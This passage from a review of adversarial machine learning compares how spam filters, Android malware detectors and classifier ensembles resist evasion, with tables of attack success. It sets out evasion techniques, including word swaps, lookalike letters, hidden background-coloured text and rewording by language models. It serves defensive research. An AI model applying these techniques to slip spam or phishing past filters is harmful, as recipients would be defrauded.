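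*DroidBreaker* (2026) reports average feature counts for the same attack, as well as a serious problem in the original program. In a rerun with 100 apps, the program built only four apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and all four crashed on launch. After repairs, the attack succeeded against both detectors every time, and none of the 50 apps tested on a phone crashed. *DroidBreaker* also introduces its own attack, which adds or disguises features one by one with almost no side effects. This attack also evaded both detectors every time, and 46 of 50 tested apps were shown to behave as before.

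| Average number of features changed per app | Drebin | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DroidBreaker*'s attack | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, as planned | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, in the finished app | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

All of these attackers knew the weights. With the weight limits in place, an attacker who could change single features needed about six times as many changes to evade detection, while one who copied whole pieces of code needed only about 30 percent more. The code-editing tool added 13 to 16 unplanned features to the average app whichever detector it was meant to evade, which largely hid the difference between the two detectors. Sec-SVM therefore worked as its designers intended, but the benefit depended on the attacker's method, and it stopped none of the completed attacks.

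Later tests cover attackers who don't know the weights. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 225,000 apps from 2021 to 2024. The attacker could submit each modified app up to 20 times and saw only the verdict. In the case most favourable to the attacker, a surrogate model used the same learning method and features as the real detector but was trained on different apps. The table gives the share of malicious apps that got through, averaged over three feature lists.

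| How the attacker chose pieces of code | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.2% | 54.3% |
| Greedily, using the surrogate's weights | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| With a strategy learned by practising on the surrogate | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Even weights probably made no difference to the success rate of surrogate-guided attacks because the limit on attempts was generous. These attackers could evade either detector well within the limit, even though Sec-SVM required extra changes. Attackers who chose at random often ran out of attempts, so the extra changes did lower their success rate. The results therefore need not contradict the earlier finding that even weights matter most when the attacker knows which features are heavy. Under a generous limit, the success rate shows only whether evasion is possible, so the number of changes is needed to measure how much harder it has become.

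*DroidBreaker*'s tests gave a similar result when the attacker did not know the weights. With up to 300 changes and ten queries per app, the attack evaded Drebin 94 percent of the time and Sec-SVM 96 percent of the time on one collection, and evaded each of them 95 percent of the time on another.

### The smallest change that evades a forest

Finding the best attack is harder when the ensemble is made of decision trees. A tree might lower a message's score only if "meeting" and "agenda" both appear. A greedy attack would miss the pair because adding either word alone would not lower the score.

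Kantchelian and colleagues avoided this by searching over all changes together. They described the ensemble as a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve many such problems exactly. Each tree ends in leaves, and each leaf $\ell$ contributes a value $v_\ell$ to the score if the message reaches it. Let $z_\ell$ be 1 for the leaf that the altered message $\mathbf{x}'$ reaches in each tree and 0 for the rest. For yes-or-no features and a filter that flags scores of 0 or more, the problem is

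$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_i |x'_i - x_i|\\
\text{where}\quad & \sum_\ell v_\ell z_\ell < 0,\\
& \sum_{\ell \in T} z_\ell = 1 \text{ for every tree } T,\\
& \sum_{\ell \in P_q} z_\ell \;\le\; x'_{i(q)} \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\ell \in N_q} z_\ell \text{ for every question } q.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint requires the altered message to pass the filter, and the second puts it in exactly one leaf of each tree. In the third, question $q$ asks whether word $i(q)$ is present, $P_q$ contains the leaves below the answer "yes", and $N_q$ contains those below "no". The word must be present if the message ends up in a leaf in $P_q$ and absent if it ends up in one in $N_q$. A question that the message never reaches places no restriction on the word.

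The program returns the smallest change that works or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-complete in general, so the search could take far too long, but it finished for the ordinary forests in the test. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses the same search as its strongest attack for an attacker who knows the whole model.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers that tell a handwritten "2" from a "6" by attacking 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. Two of the classifiers were tree ensembles, one a random forest of 80 trees and the other a set of boosted trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. These two misclassified only 0.20 and 0.25 percent of unaltered images, while two logistic regression classifiers misclassified 1.5 percent. But the tree ensembles were the easiest of the seven to evade, whether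 the researchers counted the changed pixels or measured the total size of the change.

The two logistic regression classifiers had the same error rate, but the one with a penalty on absolute weights, which makes many weights exactly zero, was much easier to evade than the one with a penalty on squared weights. Kantchelian and colleagues attributed this to large weights on a few pixels. The results of the exact attack on linear classifiers thus support the case for even weights, while the result for trees shows that having many members does not necessarily make an ensemble safer.

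Calzavara and colleagues' test on Spambase showed that forests are brittle on spam as well as on digits, but a weak attack can hide this. In McFadden and colleagues' tests with a matching surrogate, the greedy attack that evaded linear detectors almost every time succeeded against random forests only 65.8 percent of the time. Random choices succeeded 70.7 percent of the time, and the learned strategy 93.3 percent. Testing only the greedy attack would have made forests look much safer than linear detectors.

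Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to harden the boosted trees by retraining them on images altered to evade them. In each of 1,000 rounds, a faster, approximate attack changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, and the next tree learned from both the original and the altered images. Training used more than 11 million altered images in total. The finished classifier made slightly fewer errors on unaltered images than before, and an attacker had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any of the other classifiers. The exact search had not finished on this classifier after a day, so the true minimum number of pixel changes could be lower than the figure reported.

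However, when Kantchelian and colleagues measured the size of the changes instead of the number of changed pixels, the hardened classifier was easier to evade than the original. It had learned to withstand large changes to a few pixels but had become more vulnerable to small changes to many. This trade-off would not arise in a filter that records only which words occur, because each word is either present or absent and a change has only one possible size. Kantchelian and colleagues did not test the method on email and did not know whether it would work on other data.

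How well retraining works also depends on which attack supplies the examples. When McFadden and colleagues retrained Android detectors on apps from their learned attack, both that attack and the greedy one succeeded less than 17 percent of the time, even with full access to the detector. Detectors retrained on the greedy attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the learned one. The protection also weakened when attackers had pieces of code that the defender had not used in training. A spam filter retrained on one list of good words could be similarly weak against a new list.

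### Ensembles in image recognition

Ensembles of neural networks have been tested mainly on image classification. In most of these tests, the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly, so that a person would still recognise the picture.

Early work undermined the idea of combining several imperfect defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combinations. Two were made of parts designed to work together, and the third joined three independent defences. An attacker who took the whole defence into account evaded each of the three combinations with small changes.

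Later designers tried to make the members of an ensemble differ more. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), by Pang and colleagues, describes a training method for ensembles that average their networks' outputs. The method rewards the networks for ranking the wrong answers differently. All of them should recognise a cat, but one might rank "dog" second while another ranks "frog" second. An altered image that pushes one network towards "dog" might then not push the others the same way.

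In the original tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the ensemble was 48 percent accurate under attack. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the attacks had stopped after only ten steps. When they let one of the same attacks take larger steps and run until it stopped improving, accuracy fell to 10 percent. It fell to zero when they repeated that attack from different starting points and added a second attack that searched differently. Disagreement among the ensemble's members had slowed the search for altered images that fooled it, but those images still existed.

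Two other ensembles failed in the same study. In one, each network learned a different way of dividing the ten classes into two groups, and the ensemble chose the class that best fitted all the networks' answers. It had seemed robust because numerical instability in its calculations made the attack less effective. The other took a majority vote among three networks that used different numerical precision. Fooling two of them would have been enough, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of all three outputs, which still reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent.

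"Ensemble everything everywhere", a more recent defence, gives one network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It takes predictions from several of the network's internal layers and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any very confident prediction. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that this rule and the random noise hid how an attack should change the image. They replaced the rule with a plain average, averaged out the noise, found images that fooled this simplified version, and then tried those images on the full defence.

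| Ensemble | Images | Accuracy before the adaptive attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about wrong answers | CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0% |
| Different divisions of the classes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | Under 5% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The "before" figures were also measured under attack, but with a less suitable one. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacker of the first ensemble could change each pixel only about a third as much as the attackers of the others. The last two rows come from a test on 100 images from each collection and correct an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a programming error had allowed changes much larger than permitted.

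Choosing an ensemble member at random for each input has not solved the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, used an attack built for random choice and found such ensembles of neural networks more vulnerable than a single network trained on attacked images. Standard tests had suggested the opposite, but the paper showed mathematically that the usual adaptive attack gives a false sense of security. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out the conditions under which random choice can help and proposes a training method based on them. Random choice is also of limited value for bulk email, because a message that fools half of the equally likely members still reaches about half of the recipients.

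### What applies to filters that check words

Accuracy figures from image recognition are a poor guide to how many words a spammer must change, because a spammer changes a few words completely instead of making thousands of slight changes.

Some of the image defences would not make sense for spam. Pang and colleagues' method rewards classifiers for disagreeing about the wrong answers, which is impossible in a spam filter because it has only two possible answers, and only one of them is wrong for any message.

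The broken image ensembles also do not undermine the modest gains that Biggio and colleagues measured for bagging in 2010. The image defences looked strong because the attacks used to test them missed changes that would have worked, whereas the worst-case attack on the averaged word filters was already the best possible.

The warning applies to ensembles whose verdicts are not simple sums. The ensemble with models of legitimate mail, the PDF detector with an "uncertain" verdict and Yang and Chen's weighted forests might all withstand an attack designed against them, but the published results don't show that they would.

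One of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen cases was not an ensemble but is the closest to word changes, because the defence was meant to withstand large changes to a few pixels. It compressed each image before classifying it. Its designers reported more than 75 percent accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in their attack, changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough to fool the classifier, about the same as with no defence. Weak testing can therefore mislead designers just as badly when the attacker makes a few large changes.

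The Android results apply best to spam filtering, because Drebin also uses features that are either present or absent and scores them with a weighted sum. Adding or misspelling one word changes very few features, so a spammer who edits word by word resembles the attacker who needed six times as many changes against Sec-SVM. A spammer who pastes in whole paragraphs of legitimate mail is more like the attacker who copied pieces of code, and the more even weights might hardly hinder that spammer.

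## What extra word changes cost a spammer

Researchers who test even weights and ensembles usually count the words a spammer must change, and treat a higher count as better protection. But a spammer who sends a million copies of a message works out the changes once and lets a program apply them. Going from 10 changed words to 50 may then make almost no difference to the spammer, unless the changes make the message less effective at selling.

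### Insertions, deletions and the sales pitch

Suppose a spammer sends $N$ messages. A share $p$ of them reach an inbox, and a share $r$ of those lead to a sale worth $v$. If sending a message costs $c$ and finding the right word changes costs a one-off amount $F$, the profit is

$$N(p\,r\,v - c) - F.$$

Inserting good words raises $p$, and finding more of them raises $F$. Inserting them hardly affects $r$ if readers never notice them. The spammer can put the words far below the pitch or, in an HTML email, print them in the same colour as the background, although this carries some risk because filters can check for hidden text. Deleting words is more likely to lower $r$, because a message that no longer mentions pills will sell fewer of them, and that loss grows with every message sent.

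As an invented example, if a million messages reach inboxes and one in 50,000 leads to a $50 sale, the spammer takes in $1,000. A filter that doubles the cost of finding good words from $100 to $200 costs the spammer another $100. A filter that forces the spammer to delete words, and so halves the response, costs $500. Deleting 20 words can therefore cost a spammer much more than inserting 20.

### Swapping a word for its equivalent

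A spammer can often avoid the damage of deleting a word by replacing it instead. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) studied attackers who write "cash" for "money" or "claerance" for "clearance". They assumed that each spam message in the data was the version its sender most wanted to deliver. The attacker searches for the lowest-cost altered version that passes the filter, with limits on both queries and cost. If the lowest-cost version found exceeds the cost limit, the attacker sends the original.

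Earlier models, including Lowd and Meek's, added up a cost for every feature that differed from the ideal message. Li and Vorobeychik gave each feature $i$ a group $F_i$ of acceptable substitutes, which includes the feature itself. With $\mathbf{x}$ for the ideal message, $\mathbf{x}'$ for the altered one and $a_i$ for the importance of feature $i$ to the attacker, the cost is

$$c(\mathbf{x}',\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \;\min_{j\in F_i,\; x'_j \ne x_j} a_i\,|x'_j - x_i|.$$

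A feature adds nothing to the cost if no feature in its group has changed. The table applies both cost models to a message that contains "money" but not "cash". The two words form a group, and each has an importance of 1.

| Change | Cost when every changed feature counts | Cost when substitution is free |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Insert "cash" and keep "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |

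The older model assigns replacement the highest cost of the three changes, although replacing a word does the least harm to the pitch. A cost of zero is probably too low for misspellings, since some readers distrust messages that contain them, but it is closer to the truth for good synonyms. In simulated attacks on filters for the Enron collection of company email, allowing letter substitutions greatly reduced the attacker's cost, and larger groups reduced it further. This put evasion within more attackers' budgets.

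Spreading weight evenly across words helps against some word swaps. In a linear filter, replacing word $i$ with word $j$ lowers the score by $w_i - w_j$. If "money" has a weight of 3 and "cash" has a weight of 0.5, the swap removes 2.5 points, but if both have a weight of 1.75, it removes none. But a misspelling that was not in the filter's training data has no weight, so swapping it in removes the full weight of the original word. There are 22,725 ways to replace one or two letters of "clearance" with other letters, far too many for a dictionary to list for every word.

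### Why short word lists make swaps easier

A designer who shortens the dictionary also removes possible substitutes. Li and Vorobeychik tested this with naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network. For Enron, they trained on 3,172 emails and tested on 2,000, using dictionaries of 5 to 1,000 words chosen by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail. They ran similar tests on Ling-spam, a collection from a linguistics mailing list, and on a set of internet advertisements.

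Without an attacker, the error rate typically stopped improving once the dictionary reached a certain number of words. With an attacker, the best number tended to be higher, and evasion could account for most of the errors. Letter substitution could make the shift larger. A designer who chose the dictionary's length by its accuracy on ordinary mail would therefore tend to make it too short.

Their simpler remedy is to group equivalent words into single features and learn one weight for each group in training. The filter records a 1 if any word in the group is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" leaves the score unchanged. On Enron, this often did much better under attack than two existing methods that model the contest between filter and attacker as a game. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even an ordinary SVM made few errors.

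A filter that groups words by spelling might treat short words like "cash" and "case" as the same, because they differ by only one letter, and lose information it needs to recognise legitimate mail. Grouping by meaning avoids this but misses new misspellings.

The second remedy is to train a linear filter against each attacker's best response, calculated from that attacker's own costs. Training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which normally removes words from the filter. Yet the trained filters used more words when the attacker had more queries, without any direct reward for even weights. They also beat the alternatives on all three collections.

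### Training against what the attacker can afford

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) extended this work on yes-or-no features to two kinds of attacker, both of whom know the filter. One looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message through and gives up if that cost is too high. The other weighs the cost of each change against how legitimate the message will appear, and may change more than is needed to get through.

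In the test with the first attacker, training against the attacker's best response did significantly better than an SVM that penalised only its largest weight. That penalty is the natural choice when each changed word costs the same, so the result suggests that modelling the attacker's costs and limits directly can work better than relying on even weights. But the exact method could handle only dozens of features, while a word filter may need thousands.

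A retraining method is more practical. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the filter.
2. Find the attacker's best altered version of each spam message.
3. Add any new versions to the training data, labelled as spam.
4. Repeat until there are no new versions to add.

After the last round, the training data include the best attack on the finished filter for every spam message. The training loss therefore includes the losses from all these attacks, plus others, so it is an upper limit on the loss under attack. The program reduces this limit by reducing the training loss. The limit applies to the training messages and holds only if step 2 finds the best attack, which is an NP-hard problem for many kinds of attack.

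Retraining usually took between 5 and 20 rounds. On the Enron data with 30 yes-or-no features, the retrained filters were nearly as good as those from the exact method. With 2,000 features, ordinary logistic regression and SVM filters did badly when the attacker faced only a small penalty for changes, while the retrained filters performed about the same whatever the penalty. On unaltered images of handwritten digits, retraining never made a classifier significantly worse.

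### A longer life for each filter

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao considered it inevitable that spammers would damage even a robust filter's features one by one until the designer had to invent new features and train a replacement. But they argued that a filter with widely spread weights lasts longer, giving the defender more time to respond. If spammers disable one feature a week, a filter that tolerates ten missing features lasts twice as long as one that tolerates five.

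The extra time is valuable because a filter that lasts twice as long needs half as many rounds of labelling new messages. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated retraining a weak solution because spammers adapt quickly, while the defender has to get a large number of messages labelled. If the public supplies the labels, spammers can also submit false ones.

However, the argument assumes that spammers find the useful changes gradually. A spammer who trains a surrogate filter gets a ranking of all the words at once, so changing ten words may take no longer than changing five. Dekel and colleagues tested fixed attacks on stored data and did not measure how long a filter lasted. They suggested that later work study adaptive attackers, who corrupt features over time.

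### Neural filters and changed words

Recent filters often use neural networks, which can account for word order and context. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained or adapted six such filters and tested them on the Enron Spam collection. To choose which words to attack, they used one of the filters, an LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence), to score how spammy each word was on its own. The word attacks targeted 3 percent of the words in the collection.

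| Filter | Accuracy, no attack | Chosen words deleted | Chosen words replaced with synonyms | Letters inserted in chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 65.4% | 96.3% | 64.4% |
| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 79.6% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 77.6% | 97.1% | 77.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 80.5% | 97.4% | 79.9% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 85.4% |
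| DistilBERT (pre-trained) | 97.3% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 63.7% |

About half the test messages were legitimate, so a filter that let everything through would have roughly 50 percent accuracy. The LSTM's accuracy fell sharply, partly because the attack used the LSTM's own score for each word. The attacks could also change legitimate mail, which a spammer cannot do.

The synonym attack changed very little because many of the chosen words had no synonym in the program's list, so the high scores in that column do not mean that these filters can withstand rewording. Inserting letters did about as much damage as deleting the words in most of the filters, and more in DistilBERT. A misspelling usually harms the sales pitch much less than a missing word does, which supports Li and Vorobeychik's criticism of counting all changes equally.

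Cleaning up misspelled text can restore some of a classifier's lost accuracy. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested five phishing classifiers against DeepWordBug, a program that misspells the words a classifier depends on most. Logistic regression fell from 89.0 to 2.4 percent accuracy after changes to about 22 percent of the words, or nine or ten words in an average 43-word message. An SVM fell from 87.8 to 5.2 percent. After two stages of text clean-up, logistic regression correctly classified 94 percent of the messages that had fooled it, and the SVM 78 percent. Adjusting the weights on correctly spelled words could not have made the misspellings so much less effective.

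### Phone messages and voting filters

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested text-message spam filters, including commercial phone apps and voting ensembles. They altered 300 spam messages while leaving web addresses and phone numbers intact. One attack replaced common spam words with words used in similar contexts. Another replaced ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а".

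| Filter | Unaltered spam caught | Words replaced | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM that checks single words | 76.8% | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| Random forest that checks single words | 61.7% | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| BERT (pre-trained neural network) | 99.0% | 97.2% | 41.3% |
| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6% | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| Seven filters, any one can flag | 99.7% | 98.5% | 85.0% |
| Seven filters, majority vote | 89.0% | 35.2% | 17.6% |
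| Seven filters, all must agree | 51.0% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

The seven filters in the ensembles included the SVM, the random forest and BERT. A majority vote did much worse than BERT alone because most of the other members were easy to fool. Letting any member flag a message worked far better, but the ensemble then repeats every member's false alarms. Individually, the members wrongly flagged between 0.28 and 2.90 percent of legitimate messages, so the ensemble must wrongly flag between 2.9 and about 6.4 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for BERT alone.

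When spammers replaced words, the ensemble caught only 1.3 percentage points more spam than BERT, which hardly justifies so many extra false alarms. When they used lookalike letters, it caught 44 points more. Much of that gain probably came from one member, an LSTM that caught 72.4 percent by itself. A designer might get most of the benefit by combining only BERT and the LSTM.

Lookalike letters also do little harm to the spammer's message, since it looks the same to the reader. Salman and colleagues sent test messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, and both lookalike letters and invisible characters arrived intact. Retraining BERT on examples that included lookalikes raised detection of that attack to 99.5 percent. When they retrained it only on inserted letters and invisible characters, it caught 79.7 percent of messages with lookalikes, so retraining worked best against the kinds of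 change it had covered.

### Rewriting the whole message

A language model can reword an entire spam message in one step without changing the offer. If a filter can withstand 20 changed words and a rewrite changes 100, the spammer pays for one rewrite rather than 100 separate edits. Raising the filter's limit from 20 to 40 may then make no difference to the cost.

A rewrite doesn't necessarily evade the filter, though, because its changes are not aimed at the heaviest words and may introduce others that the filter associates with spam. Spreading weight over many such words could make this more likely. But the spammer can ask for several versions and send test messages until one gets through. If each version independently has a chance $q$ of passing, the average number of attempts is $1/q$, so a defence that lowers $q$ from 20 to 5 percent raises the average from 5 attempts to 20. This average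 would be a more useful measure of the effort of rewriting than the number of changed words, though the spammer could still use the successful version for a whole campaign.

There is little evidence on rewritten email. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which rephrasing by language models substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint, and SVM and logistic regression classifiers. The 2025 paper gives no detection rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

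Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch, then used them to test the filters they had trained on Enron Spam.

| Filter | Accuracy on Enron Spam | Accuracy on GPT-3.5 email |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 45.6% |
| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 32.2% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 39.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 39.8% |
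| Transformer | 97.2% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 71.0% |

Five of the six filters did worse than guessing. Since the legitimate emails were also new and machine-written, the result reflects how poorly these filters handled unfamiliar writing more than how well rewriting evades them. DistilBERT's earlier training on a large amount of other text probably helped it.

Filters can learn to recognise machine-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study of such attacks on about 9,000 staff members. A detector built in that study identified 98.96 percent of the emails. The paper also describes a detector trained only on ordinary phishing and legitimate mail. On a collection that included 333 machine-written phishing emails, it still achieved an F1 score of 91 percent, a measure that accounts for both missed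 and false detections. Rewriting weakens filters that depend on particular words, but it doesn't remove every sign of a fraudulent request.

### What mail providers use

Large mail providers do not rely on a fixed list of words. Hotoğlu and colleagues say Gmail combines hundreds of rules with machine learning, and cite a success rate of 99.9 percent for both Gmail and Yahoo. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) gives the same figure for Google, whose system also uses Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. This rate covers all the spam a provider receives, most of which may be easy to recognise, so it is a poor measure of how well a filter catches messages altered to evade it.

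Google announced in 2023 that Gmail was using RETVec, a text encoder that converts words to numbers before classification. Its designers trained it to give a misspelled word nearly the same numbers as the correct spelling. RETVec works like Li and Vorobeychik's groups of equivalent words, but it doesn't need a list of every variant. It makes misspellings less useful to spammers, but it is not designed to stop them from rewriting the message in correctly spelled words.

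Signals outside the text are harder to change by rewording. Filters can check the sender's past behaviour, whether the server is allowed to send from the address, where the links lead and how many recipients complain. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep complaint rates low. Spammers can replace addresses and websites too, but that costs more than replacing a word, so it can make sense to give such a signal a large weight.

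### Evidence from real spammers

The experiments on even weights and ensembles used stored messages and simulated attackers. They measured accuracy or counted changes, and did not record what real spammers spent or whether they sent less mail. Providers' overall success rates don't separate the effect of these two defences from that of sender checks, link checks and frequent retraining. This work therefore provides no direct public evidence that either defence has raised spammers' costs in practice.

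The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter. Li and colleagues, who used the data to test their retraining method, found that these people were much less effective than automated attacks, and concluded that tests with automated attacks probably overstate the danger in many settings. Extra changes may therefore be a burden for someone editing by hand, but the volunteers were not professional spammers and had no program or language model to do the editing. A mail provider could measure the effect directly by giving random groups of users filters that differ only in how evenly they spread their weights and recording how quickly spammers learn to evade each one.
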